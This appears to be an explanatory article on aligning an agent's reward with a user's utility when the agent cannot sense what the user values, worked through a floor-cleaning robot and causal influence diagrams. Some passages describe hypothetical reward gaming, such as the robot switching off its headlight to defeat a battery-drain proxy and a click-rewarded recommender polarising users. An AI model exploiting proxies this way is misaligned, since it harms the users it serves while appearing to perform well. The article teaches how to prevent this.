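# Adjusting an agent's reward to match a user's utility when the agent cannot observe what the user values

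## What the user values and what the agent can sense

User-agent value alignment is the problem of choosing a goal for an artificial agent so that pursuing it serves the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The goal takes the form of a reward, a number that the builders design or train the agent to maximise. Often the builders can't use the obvious reward, the user's own measure of how well things have gone, because the user cares about facts that the agent can't detect.

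*User-Agent Value Alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002), a paper for the AAAI symposium *Safe Learning Agents*, describes this difficulty. The paper drew little notice, and a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* counted 18 citations of it. The same contributor points out that it used the term "value alignment" twelve years before the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2014 essay, from which the current use of "alignment" largely descends. Nobody seems to know whether Russell took the phrase from Shapiro and Shachter.

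### A robot that cannot see scratches

Suppose a robot is cleaning a floor. Its user cares whether the floor ends up clean and whether the scrubbing scratches it. Each of these is an attribute, a fact about the world that matters to the user whether or not any machine can detect it. The robot has a dirt sensor but no scratch sensor. Its features are the quantities it can sense or compute, and its reward can depend only on them. The dirt sensor's reading and the robot's record of how hard it scrubbed are both features.

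Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the user. A dirty floor without a scratch has utility 0. Cleaning it adds 10 and scratching it subtracts 30, so a clean floor with a scratch has utility −20. These numbers get their meaning from choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms of consistency, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. A scrub that is sure to clean the floor but scratches it with probability *q* has an expected utility of 10 − 30*q*, which is zero at *q* = 1/3. The user would therefore accept up to a one-in-three risk of a scratch to get a dirty floor cleaned.

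The robot can scrub gently or hard. Its designer was thinking about dirt and gave it a reward of 10 for a clean floor and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Chance of a clean floor | Chance of a scratch | Expected reward | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub gently | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Scrub hard | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9 | 3 |

The expected reward of hard scrubbing is 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 6 for gentle scrubbing, so the robot scrubs hard. The user's expected utility from hard scrubbing is 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 3. It doesn't matter whether the scratches fall mostly on the clean floors, because this utility adds the two attributes. Over a hundred floors, the user can expect about 90 clean ones and 20 scratched ones, but would prefer 60 clean ones and no scratches.

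How far the robot goes wrong depends on how much a scratch matters to the user and how often hard scrubbing causes one. If a scratch lowered the user's utility by less than 15, or if hard scrubbing scratched fewer than one floor in ten, hard scrubbing would be the better choice for the user too, and the same incomplete reward would do no harm. An incomplete reward can therefore seem good until the robot has to clean softer floors, which scratch more often.

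### Reward over many steps

A robot that works its way through a house makes a series of decisions, and the usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the world reached that state.

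A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a clean floor counts 10 now, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the work never ends: a reward of 10 at every step forever adds up to 100.

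This model doesn't fit the robot because the robot doesn't observe whether the floor has a scratch, which is part of the state of the world. A model in which the agent observes only part of the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Since the agent can't observe the full state, its policy has to depend on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The textbook version of this model still lets the reward depend on the hidden part of the state. But a robot that has to calculate its own reward as it works can't apply a rule like "minus 30 for a scratch", because it has no way to tell whether there is a scratch.

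### The principal-agent problem without a shared vocabulary

Economists have long studied a related problem, called the principal-agent problem. An employer (the principal) delegates work to an employee (the agent), who has his own aims and whom the employer can't watch all day. The problem is to find incentives, such as a bonus, that lead the employee to serve the employer's aims by pursuing his own. Such incentives often misfire. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), a paper about robots that have to learn what their user wants, cites a 1975 management article titled "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B".

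Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also distinguish human agents from artificial ones. People have desires of their own, which is the source of the problem economists study. An artificial agent has only the reward its builders give it, so on their account AI misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because a designer who could characterise the correct reward could program it in. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, think the two problems are more similar than this suggests. An employer can't reprogram an employee's dislike of hard work and has to work around it, but programmers also work around the limits of the software they build on, and parents and managers do try to change what people want.

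A designer may know exactly what the user values and still be unable to program those values directly into the agent's reward. The cleaning robot's user assigns 10 to clean and minus 30 to a scratch, but the robot has no feature called "scratch". In the economists' problem, principal and agent have different values. Shapiro and Shachter added the complication that the two also "lack a common problem frame", as happens when the agent is a machine with limited percepts and actions. An incentive has to refer to something both parties can recognise, and only the user can recognise a scratch, the outcome they most want to discourage.

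They claim in their abstract to prove constructively that it is always possible to create the necessary conditions for trust between two such parties. By itself, this is a modest claim, since necessary conditions may not be sufficient. Shapiro and Gervasio (2003) go further in a later summary, *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*. They write that a designer can achieve alignment "between any user and any agent", and credit the result to Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis. They divide alignment into structural alignment, a condition on which features enter the agent's reward, and functional alignment, in which the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer. To achieve alignment, the designer may have to give the agent surrogate features, which stand in for attributes it cannot sense.

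The same paper contains an example of this, though Shapiro and Gervasio use it to demonstrate something else. They simulated a car on a three-lane loop of freeway among several hundred others. The car could sense such things as its target speed, the distance to the cars ahead and behind, and whether it was safe to change lanes. They kept its driving skills the same and changed only the reward, and the car learned very different driving styles. One version, the "goldfish driver", carried an imaginary fishbowl that it could not sense. Its reward penalised speeding up, slowing down and changing lanes as surrogates for spilling water. This version learned to cut in front of faster vehicles less often than any other. It also followed the car in front more closely than any other, which Shapiro and Gervasio attribute to its avoiding changes of speed. A passenger with a real fishbowl might not want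 the car to follow so closely.

All of this assumes a single user, and matching a reward to that user's utility doesn't settle whose utility the reward ought to match. If the cleaning robot's user is a tenant who doesn't mind scratched floors, a robot that scrubs hard suits the user but wrongs the landlord. Korinek and Balwit would call that direct alignment without social alignment, because the system serves its operator but harms somebody else. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) builds this concern into the definition of alignment by asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it.

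### Three faults that leave the same scratches

A robot can ruin a floor for reasons unrelated to its reward, in which case adjusting the reward may not fix the problem. Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps. The principal identifies her goals, she conveys them to the agent, and the agent turns them into actions. The first two steps concern the reward. The last can fail in two distinct ways: the agent may lack information, or it may use the information it has poorly.

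**The reward omits an attribute.** This is the fault in the table. The robot has the odds right and picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the reward has no term for scratches. The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) has the same shape: the user draws utility from *L* attributes of the world, and the agent's reward covers only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. For the cleaning robot *L* is 2 and *J* is 1. A change of reward addresses this fault directly, provided some feature carries information about the missing attribute. The robot knows how hard it scrubs, so the designer can charge it 6 for every hard scrub, the average damage that a hard scrub does. The expected rewards are then 6 and 3, the same as the user's expected utilities, and the robot scrubs gently. (A reward set in this way, to the user's expected utility given the features, is an aligned reward.)

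**The agent lacks information.** Suppose that one floor in five is soft wood, which hard scrubbing always scratches, and the rest are tile, which it never scratches. The overall chance that hard scrubbing causes a scratch is still 0.2. A robot that could tell wood from tile would scrub the tile hard and the wood gently, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4. A robot that can't tell them apart gets an expected utility of at most 6, whatever its reward. To gain the other 2.4, it needs a sensor that can distinguish wood from tile.

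The robot's information can also be wrong. Suppose the designer subtracts from the robot's reward 30 times the robot's own estimate of the chance of a scratch, which it can compute. If the robot wrongly puts that chance at one in twenty, it expects 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 from hard scrubbing and keeps scratching floors. The designer can correct for this error by penalizing hard scrubbing itself, as above, but only if they know the true chance of a scratch.

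*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates an agent's values from the accuracy of its beliefs. In one example, the principal must bet on which of two equally likely states holds, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. On her own she expects 0. An agent with the same payoffs, whose beliefs always lean strongly towards the true state, picks the winning bet every time, so delegating is worth 1 to her, all of it due to the agent's accuracy. The paper also shows that accuracy can make up for some misalignment, so that delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational even when the agent's values differ noticeably from the principal's. Similarly, even with its faulty reward, the cleaning robot is worth 3 to a user whose only alternative is to leave the floor dirty.

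**The agent optimises badly.** Herrmann and colleagues assume this fault away, since their agents always maximise expected utility; the third factor in their analysis, "reach", is the range of acts open to the agent. Real agents have to learn, and they can learn the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct. Suppose the robot has the corrected reward, tries each kind of scrubbing once, and then always uses the one that got the higher reward. A gentle scrub gets a reward of 10 or 0. A hard scrub, after the penalty of 6, gets 4 or minus 6. With probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, the gentle trial fails and the hard one succeeds, so the robot always scrubs hard from then on.

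Shapiro and Gervasio report a much larger effect of the same kind on their freeway. Two cars had the same reward, but one had to learn from scratch among more than 20,000 situation-action pairs, while the other followed a hand-written driving plan that left only 24. The car with the plan learned about a hundred times faster and was still earning more reward after 250,000 rounds of learning. More practice or a better starting plan helps a poor optimiser. A designer can also speed up learning through the reward by using potential-based shaping, which adds guidance at each step without changing which policy is best.

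## Checking that the agent's features cover its effects on the user

Subtracting 6 from the cleaning robot's reward for every hard scrub works because pressing hard is the only way this robot can scratch a floor. If it could also scratch floors another way, the penalty would not account for those scratches. So before designers work out any reward values, they have to check that the features in the reward capture every way the agent can affect what the user values.

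Shapiro and Gervasio call this condition structural value alignment. They define it as a conditional independence relation which ensures that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also enter the agent's reward. (LaCroix uses nearly the same phrase for a question about governance, which is a separate matter.)

### What the condition requires

Two facts are independent if learning one doesn't change how likely you think the other is. Some facts become independent only once you know a third. Suppose a burglar can set off an alarm, and a security company phones you when the alarm rings. A call is evidence of a burglary. But if you already know that the alarm rang, the call gives you no further evidence of one. The call and the burglary are conditionally independent given the alarm.

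Write *x* for the values of the features in the reward, *y* for the user's attributes, *a* for what the agent does and *o* for what it observes. Structural alignment requires that

P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *o*) = P(*y* | *x*)

for every combination of actions and observations that can occur. On the left is the probability of *y* for someone who knows the features and also everything the agent did and saw. On the right is the probability for someone who knows only the features. If the two are always equal, the features already contain everything that the agent's behaviour and observations reveal about the user's attributes.

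Suppose the robot's dirt sensor never errs, and scratches are as common on clean floors as on dirty ones. If the reward depends only on the dirt reading, the condition fails, because the chance of a scratch still depends on the robot's action once the reading is known. A clean floor has no scratch if the robot scrubbed gently and a 20% chance of one if it scrubbed hard. Adding brush pressure as a surrogate feature for scratches fixes this. Once you know that the pressure was high, the chance of a scratch is 20%, and nothing else about the robot's behaviour changes it.

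The condition covers observations as well as actions, and the robot may not benefit from a good sensor if its reward leaves observations out. In the earlier example, hard scrubbing scratches only the one floor in five that is soft wood. The designer now gives the robot a sensor that tells wood from tile, but leaves floor type out of the reward. The chance that a hard scrub leaves a scratch now depends on what the robot saw, and is 1 for wood and 0 for tile. The reward still subtracts 6 for a hard scrub on any floor, so the robot scrubs gently everywhere, and the user's expected utility is 6 when it could be 8.4. With floor type included, the reward subtracts 30 for a hard scrub on wood and nothing on tile, and the robot scrubs each floor as the user would want.

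Structural alignment concerns how the world works, so it doesn't require the user's preferences to have any particular form. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) studies a different kind of independence, in which one fact is irrelevant to the value of another. The robot's user has preferences like this, because a scratch lowers their utility by 30 whether or not the floor is clean. If the user minded scratches only on clean floors, the agent would need different reward values but could keep the same features.

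### Tracing paths in an influence diagram

Designers can draw an influence diagram to check the condition without knowing any probabilities. The diagram is a network of nodes in which an arrow means that one thing directly influences another. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws decisions as rectangles, utilities as octagons and everything else as circles. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. To check structural alignment, designers have to use the user's utility in the diagram.

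The robot that can only scrub gently or hard has two paths from its decision to the user's utility:

- scrubbing → pressure → clean floor → utility
- scrubbing → pressure → scratch → utility

The dirt sensor never errs, so its reading and "clean floor" can be a single node. A reward that depends only on this reading covers the path through the clean floor but not the path through the scratch. If the reward also depends on pressure, it covers both paths.

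Following the arrows forward from the decision finds most of the gaps, but not all of them. Information can also travel against an arrow, as it does when a ringing alarm makes you suspect a burglar. The full test, called d-separation, therefore considers every path between two nodes, whichever way its arrows point. It has two rules:

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path.
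- In a collider (A → B ← C), the path is blocked until you learn B, or something that B influences. Learning it opens the path.

The alarm shows why observing a collider opens the path between its causes instead of blocking it. Suppose a small earthquake can also set off the alarm, and that earthquakes and burglaries are unrelated. If your alarm is ringing and you hear that there has just been an earthquake, you have less reason to suspect a burglar.

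A collider can turn a promising surrogate feature into a harmful one. Suppose the robot has no floor-type sensor, and its travel speed doesn't affect the floor. It rattles whenever it travels fast, and on wood it rattles at any speed. In the designer's trials, the robot travels slowly half the time, and 60% of its hard scrubs rattle. These are the 50% that are fast and another 10% that are slow but on wood. A third of the rattling scrubs leave a scratch, and none of the quiet ones do. So the designer adds rattling to the features and gives a hard scrub a penalty of 10 if it rattles and no penalty if it doesn't.

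The robot now does best by scrubbing hard and travelling slowly. It rattles on only one floor in five and expects 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 7, which beats the 6 it would get from scrubbing gently. It still scratches one floor in five, so the user gets 3. Before the designer added the rattle, the user got 6. No arrow leads from speed to scratches, but there is a path

speed → rattle ← floor type → scratch → utility

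and putting the rattle in the reward opens it. Adding speed to the features as well closes it again, because a rattle then counts as evidence of wood only when the robot was travelling slowly.

If the features block every path, the attributes are conditionally independent of the agent's actions and observations, whatever the probabilities are. Everitt and colleagues note that if a path stays open, independence fails for some probabilities, though not necessarily the real ones. The test can therefore lead a designer to add an unnecessary feature, but it won't miss a necessary one as long as the diagram is right. A missing arrow in the diagram is more serious, because the test will then pass a reward that omits a needed feature.

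The same kind of diagram can reveal gaps in systems that have no body. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that chooses posts to show a user and is rewarded for the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers don't want the algorithm to use polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable. If the user's utility also depends on their opinions, the diagram has a path from posts to opinions to utility. Clicks aren't on that path. They are a consequence of opinions, and a user can produce the same number of clicks whether or not the algorithm has changed their opinions.

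### From attributes and actions to features

To find out which surrogate features the agent needs, designers can go through the following steps:

1. List the attributes that the user's utility depends on.
2. List everything the agent can do, including the settings it can choose for each action.
3. For each action and each attribute, trace how the action could change the attribute, and check whether a feature in the reward blocks that path. Do the same for anything the agent observes that bears on an attribute.
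4. Where a path is open, add a surrogate feature that blocks it.
5. Repeat the check with the new feature included, since it may have opened a path through a collider.

The lists of attributes and actions help complete each other. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, introduces the danger of a badly specified reward with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. If asked what he valued, Midas might not have thought to mention that his food should stay edible. But if he had listed the things he touched in a day, he would have quickly come to his food and then his daughter.

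A robot can also gain new actions after its designer finishes the check. Suppose somebody fits the cleaning robot with a rough pad, which it can use at low pressure. The rough pad cleans the floor with probability 0.9 and scratches it with probability 0.4. The reward function still gives 10 for a clean floor and subtracts 6 for high pressure.

| Action | Pressure | Pad | Chance of a clean floor | Chance of a scratch | Expected reward | User's expected utility |
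|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub gently | Low | Soft | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Scrub hard | High | Soft | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Use the rough pad | Low | Rough | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9 | −3 |

The robot picks the rough pad, the worst of the three for the user. At low pressure, the chance of a scratch used to be 0, but now it is 0 or 0.4 depending on the pad, so the condition fails. The new path runs from the robot's decision through the pad to the scratch, bypassing pressure.

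Changing the numbers in the reward doesn't solve this. The designer could penalize low pressure too, but gentle scrubbing and the rough pad would get the same penalty, and the rough pad would still score 3 higher because it cleans more floors. Since the reward depends only on the dirt reading and the pressure, the designer could make gentle scrubbing score higher than the rough pad only by rewarding a dirty floor more than a clean one at low pressure.

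No single penalty for low pressure is correct, because the average damage done at low pressure depends on how often the robot uses the rough pad. The right penalty is 0 if it never does and 12 if it always does. But how often it uses the rough pad depends on the penalty. Structural alignment removes this circularity, because the user's expected utility given the features then doesn't depend on the robot's policy.

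The designer can fix this by adding pad type to the features. The robot knows which pad it is using, so it needs no new sensor. The designer can then set a penalty of 12 for using the rough pad at low pressure, which brings the three expected rewards to 6, 3 and −3, and the robot goes back to scrubbing gently. If the robot can also press hard with the rough pad, that combination needs its own penalty, because the damage might be much worse than the sum of the two separate penalties.

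The simulated car with the imaginary fishbowl may have a similar gap. It has six actions: speeding up or slowing down by two miles an hour, cruising, changing lanes to the left or right, and emergency braking. Its reward has one term for slowing down. If that term treats an emergency stop like a drop of two miles an hour, it doesn't cover the effect on a real fishbowl, because the two differ in how likely they are to cause a spill. The size of the change in speed would be a better feature. The car's driving program brakes in an emergency regardless of the reward, but the reward can still affect how often emergencies arise, for instance by leading the car to follow the one in front too closely.

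### Why correlation in past data isn't enough

A designer cannot always choose surrogate features by searching old records for whatever best predicts the attribute, because several features may predict it equally well. Suppose the designer has records of 1,000 scrubs with the soft pad, half of them gentle and half hard, and the robot's battery drained quickly on every hard scrub and slowly on every gentle one. In these records, battery drain predicts scratches exactly as well as pressure does, so the designer could not use statistical analysis of them to determine which feature to choose.

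Suppose the designer picks battery drain and subtracts 6 from the reward whenever the battery drains fast. The robot can also switch off its headlight, which it never did in the records, and this saves enough power to make a hard scrub's battery drain look like a gentle one's. Scrubbing hard with the headlight off then has an expected reward of 9, while the user still gets a utility of 3. Unlike pressure, which lies on the diagram's path from the robot's decision to the scratch, battery drain is a side effect, so the robot can change it without changing the damage.

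Structural alignment requires the independence to hold for everything the agent could do, including things nobody has yet seen it do. A new reward changes the agent's policy, and records show only what happened under past policies. The arrows in the diagram also have to stand for causes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that the arrows in an influence diagram don't always represent causation, and they call diagrams whose arrows do *causal* influence diagrams. With a causal diagram, one can work out the effect of an intervention, which sets a quantity to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it.

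Designers can make such interventions themselves by having the robot carry out each action in turn, including those it would never choose, and comparing how often scratches occur when the features have the same values. This wouldn't take long with the rough pad. If the pad scratches 40% of floors, the chance that ten trials leave no scratch is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%. The headlight problem is harder to detect because somebody first has to think of switching the headlight off.

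Even an instrument that detects the attribute itself may not be enough. Suppose the designer fits a scratch detector that catches 90% of scratches and never gives a false alarm. If it reports no scratch, the chance that there is one anyway is 0 after gentle scrubbing, about 2% after hard scrubbing and about 6% after using the rough pad. Because this chance depends on how the robot scrubbed, the reward has to depend on pressure and pad type as well as on the detector to meet the condition.

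### Why the condition can always be met, and what it costs

Shapiro and Gervasio note that structural alignment is always possible because *x* can be the full set of the agent's actions and observations. Anyone who knows this *x* already knows *a* and *o*, so learning them again can't change any probability. Therefore P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *o*) = P(*y* | *x*) for every user and every world.

This is nearly a tautology. It gives the agent no new information, so a robot that can't tell wood from tile still can't do better than 6, even if its reward depends on everything it has ever done. It also doesn't give the designer the probability that each action will scratch the floor. Somebody still has to supply the user's expected utility for every possible value of *x*, and the number of values grows very quickly.

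For one floor, the robot has three actions and the dirt sensor has two possible readings, which makes six cases. A house with ten rooms has 6¹⁰ possible histories, or about 60 million. At a minute each, assessing them all would take 115 years. A camera would add far more cases, since even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels can show about 10³⁰ different images. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that the assessment can become "quite large" without good surrogate features, and say they were looking for ways to reduce the work.

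A good surrogate feature reduces the designer's work by letting them treat many histories as one case. If it doesn't matter which room is which or in what order the robot cleans them, the designer only needs to count how many rooms fall into each of the six cases, which gives 3,003 possible sets of counts. If the user's utility for the house is also the sum of the utilities for the rooms, the designer can assess the utility of each case once and use those values for every room. Each of these simplifications rests on an assumption that could be false. For example, if the rough pad picks up grit in the kitchen and then scratches the hall, the order matters, and the reward needs a feature for the grit.

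Designers may accept features that meet the condition only approximately. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), a paper on testing whether an agent's values match a human's, acknowledges that the human and the agent may not have the same features, and suggests approximating what the human values with a weighted sum of features.

If an approximation keeps each action's expected reward within ε (epsilon) of the user's expected utility, the user loses at most 2ε, because at worst the reward overstates the value of the agent's choice by ε and understates the value of the best action by ε. For example, if recording brush pressure only as high or low shifts these values by no more than 0.1, the user loses at most 0.2 per floor. Ignoring the pad, by contrast, gives a reward of 9 for an action worth −3, an error of 12.

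## Setting the reward equal to the user's expected utility

Once the features in the reward cover every way the agent can affect what the user values, the designer can choose the reward's numbers. Shapiro and Gervasio give a rule for this: for each situation as the agent perceives it, the reward should equal the user's expected utility for the corresponding situation in the world. In symbols,

*R*(*x*) = E[*U*(*y*) | *x*]

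As before, *x* stands for the features and *y* for the attributes. *U*(*y*) is the user's utility from *y*. The right-hand side averages this utility over every *y* that could accompany *x*, weighted by how likely each one is.

A reward that follows this rule is aligned. Together with structural alignment, it produces functional alignment, which means that the action with the highest expected reward is always the one the user would prefer.

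### The cleaning robot's four rewards

The original robot has only a soft pad, and its features are the dirt reading and the brush pressure. Assume that the designer has already done the separate work of finding the user's utilities, which are 10 for cleaning and −30 for a scratch. Hard scrubbing scratches one floor in five, whether the floor is clean or dirty. The rule then gives four numbers.

| Dirt reading | Pressure | Chance of a scratch | Aligned reward |
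|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Low | 0 | 10 |
| Dirty | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | High | 0.2 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Dirty | High | 0.2 | 0 − 6 = −6 |

This is the familiar reward of 10 for a clean floor, minus 6 for high pressure. Hard scrubbing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, and gentle scrubbing has an expected reward of 6, so the robot scrubs gently.

The reward for a hard scrub never equals the user's actual utility. When a hard scrub leaves the floor clean, the robot gets 4, but the user's utility is 10 if the floor is unscratched and −20 if it is scratched. Four out of five of these floors are unscratched, so the user's expected utility is 4. Matching this average is enough for choosing between actions, because the user ranks gambles by their expected utility.

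The rule also works if scratches and cleaning are correlated. If hard scrubbing scratched only the floors it cleaned, two in nine of those clean floors would have a scratch. The aligned reward at high pressure would then be 10 − 30 × 2/9, or about 3.3, for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. Hard scrubbing would still have an expected reward of 0.9 × 3.3 ≈ 3.

### Why the two rankings agree

The proof for a single decision takes four lines. An agent has observed *o* and is considering action *a*. Σ means "add up over every possible value".

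1. The expected reward is Σₓ P(*x* | *a*, *o*) *R*(*x*), by the definition of an expected value.
2. Replacing *R*(*x*) with the user's expected utility turns this into Σₓ P(*x* | *a*, *o*) Σᵧ P(*y* | *x*) *U*(*y*).
3. Structural alignment lets us replace P(*y* | *x*) with P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *o*), which gives Σₓ P(*x* | *a*, *o*) Σᵧ P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *o*) *U*(*y*).
4. Adding up over *x* leaves Σᵧ P(*y* | *a*, *o*) *U*(*y*), which is the user's expected utility from the action.

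With this reward, each action's expected reward equals the user's expected utility from that action, so the same action is best by both measures. Functional alignment doesn't require the two to be equal, because some rewards with different values still rank the actions in the same order.

The independence condition is used only at line 3, but the result depends on it. Suppose the designer applies the rule using the dirt reading as the only feature. They run trials in which half the scrubs are gentle and half are hard, and find scratches on 12% of the clean floors and 4% of the dirty ones. The user's expected utility is then 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 for a clean reading and −1.2 for a dirty one, so the designer uses these values as the rewards.

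| Action | Expected reward | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub gently | 3.36 | 6 |
| Scrub hard | 5.64 | 3 |
| Average over the trials | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The reward matches the user's utility on average over the trials, but it is wrong for both gentle and hard scrubbing. It spreads the loss of utility from scratches over all the scrubs, including the gentle ones that caused none, so the robot scrubs hard. Collecting new data doesn't help. Once the robot always scrubs hard, a fifth of its floors have scratches, and the designer's new estimates are 4 for a clean reading and −6 for a dirty one. With those rewards, gentle scrubbing has an expected reward of 0 and hard scrubbing has 3, so the robot keeps scrubbing hard.

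The same thing can happen when people are measured. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that rewards are particularly hard to design for things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, which has to be inferred from observable properties such as student ratings. An agent that optimises the inferred quantity may not optimise what its designers want. For example, a school could use old records to work out the average effectiveness of teachers with a given rating, then pay teachers according to that average. Some teachers could then raise their ratings by marking more leniently, and the old average would no longer apply to them.

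### Where the proof assumes shared beliefs

The proof uses a single set of probabilities, P, so it assumes that the agent and the user have the same beliefs about the world. In practice, the user, or a designer acting for them, supplies P(*y* | *x*) when setting the reward. The agent supplies P(*x* | *a*, *o*), the probability that an action leads to each combination of features, when choosing the best action. An agent that learns by trial and error may never calculate these probabilities explicitly, but its average reward for each action reflects how often each combination follows that action.

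This division of labour is useful because the cleaning robot needs no beliefs about scratches, and the designer doesn't need to know how often each kind of scrubbing cleans a floor. The four rewards don't include the figures 0.6 and 0.9. If the brush wears down until gentle scrubbing cleans only one floor in five, but hard scrubbing works as well as before, gentle scrubbing is worth 2 and hard scrubbing is still worth 3. A robot that learns that gentle scrubbing now cleans fewer floors will switch to hard scrubbing, as the user would want, and nobody has to change the reward. If the designer had instead programmed the robot to scrub gently, the designer would have to notice the worn brush.

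How much the user contributes depends on the features. The agent's full record of actions and observations always satisfies structural alignment, but if *x* is that full record, the user has to assign a value to every action in every situation, and the agent only has to choose the action with the highest value. Functional alignment is then possible for any user and any agent because the user has already ranked the agent's actions.

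When the two parties' beliefs differ, the resulting problem depends on whose belief is mistaken. If the brush is new but the robot believes it is worn, the robot may expect gentle scrubbing to clean one floor in five. It then scrubs hard, which differs from the user's choice even though the robot's reward is perfect. The robot can discover its mistake by scrubbing a few dozen floors gently and checking its dirt sensor.

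A mistake in the user's belief about scratches is harder to discover. If the user thinks that hard scrubbing scratches one floor in twenty, the designer would set the penalty at 1.5. The robot then expects 7.5 from hard scrubbing, so it scrubs hard everywhere and scratches one floor in five. It is still functionally aligned with the user, who would have made the same choice. Practice won't correct the mistake, because the robot loses 1.5 for each hard scrub whether or not it scratches the floor.

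The agent can also know better than the user. The blog post *Policy Alignment* claims that an agent which learns the user's utility function and tries to optimise it is still not perfectly aligned with the user. This can happen when the two have different beliefs. If the brush has worn down and only the robot knows, the robot scrubs hard, while the user, who thinks the brush is fine, wants it to scrub gently. Scrubbing hard goes against the user's wishes but gains the user 1 per floor.

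Whether to call this misalignment depends on what "the action the user would prefer" means. In the proof, the user's expected utility is conditional on *o*, the agent's observations, so the preferred action is the one the user would choose if they knew exactly what the agent knows. A user may disagree with an aligned agent because one of them has seen something the other hasn't.

### "Be all you can be"

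Shapiro and Gervasio call the main consequence of alignment the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and its designers know this before they deploy it to learn from its environment.

The second half of the guarantee is more surprising, since nobody can predict exactly what a learning agent will learn. It follows from the proof because, if every action's expected reward equals the user's expected utility, any change in behaviour that raises one raises the other by the same amount. For example, a robot that chooses between gentle and hard scrubbing at random gives the user an average utility of 4.5 per floor. Learning raises that average to 6 if the robot's reward is aligned, but lowers it to 3 if the reward counts only clean floors. Shapiro and Gervasio argue that the guarantee should make people more willing to trust highly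 autonomous agents, and that it turns the problem of verifying an agent's behaviour into one of discussing whether its values are aligned.

"Everything it possibly can" still depends on what the agent can sense, do and learn. For example, a robot might clean a house where half the floors are wood and half are tile, but be unable to tell which kind it is on. Hard scrubbing scratches wood with probability 0.4 and never scratches tile.

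| Floor | User's expected utility, gentle | User's expected utility, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 | 9 − 0.4 × 30 = −3 |
| Tile | 6 | 9 |
| Unknown | 6 | 3 |

The overall chance that a hard scrub leaves a scratch is 0.2, so the aligned reward still subtracts 6 for high pressure. The robot scrubs gently everywhere and earns 6 per floor. A robot that could see the floor would scrub tile hard and wood gently, earning an average of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5. Decision theorists call the difference of 1.5 the value of information, which is the extra utility an agent can get by observing something before it decides.

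A user who watches the robot in a tiled kitchen will see it choose the worse action every time, as if its reward penalised hard scrubbing too much. But lowering the penalty enough to change this behaviour would make the robot scrub the wooden floors hard too, and the user's average utility would drop from 6 to 3.

The right reward also depends on how common each kind of floor is. If a fraction *w* of the floors are wood, a hard scrub scratches with probability 0.4*w*, and its expected utility is 9 − 12*w*. This is more than 6 when *w* is less than a quarter. If one floor in ten is wood, the aligned penalty is 1.2 and hard scrubbing has an expected utility of 7.8, so an aligned robot should scrub every floor hard, including the wood ones.

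A reward that is aligned in one house can therefore be misaligned in another, even if the same user owns both. If the user takes the robot from the half-wood house to the one with few wooden floors without changing the penalty of 6, it keeps scrubbing gently and the user loses 1.8 per floor. The user loses more if a robot with a penalty of 1.2 is moved to the half-wood house, because it scrubs hard there and the user gets 3 instead of 6. A floor sensor would also solve this problem, because a penalty of 12 for a hard scrub on wood and none on tile is right for any mixture of floors.

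Even when the robot is perfectly aligned, the user may be better off doing the job themselves. A user who can tell wood from tile and scrub as well as the robot would get 7.5 per floor, minus the disutility of the effort. If that disutility is less than 1.5 per floor, they should scrub the floors themselves. Herrmann and colleagues describe the decision to delegate as weighing an agent's misalignment against its capability under uncertainty. Here there is no misalignment, so only the robot's capability is left to weigh.

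### From one decision to many

The proof covers a single decision, but a driver makes decisions continually. The proof extends to a series of decisions if the user's utility is a discounted sum of the utility from each step, and if the features at each step meet the independence condition. The designer then sets each step's reward to the expected utility from that step. Since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the expected total reward of every policy equals the user's expected total utility.

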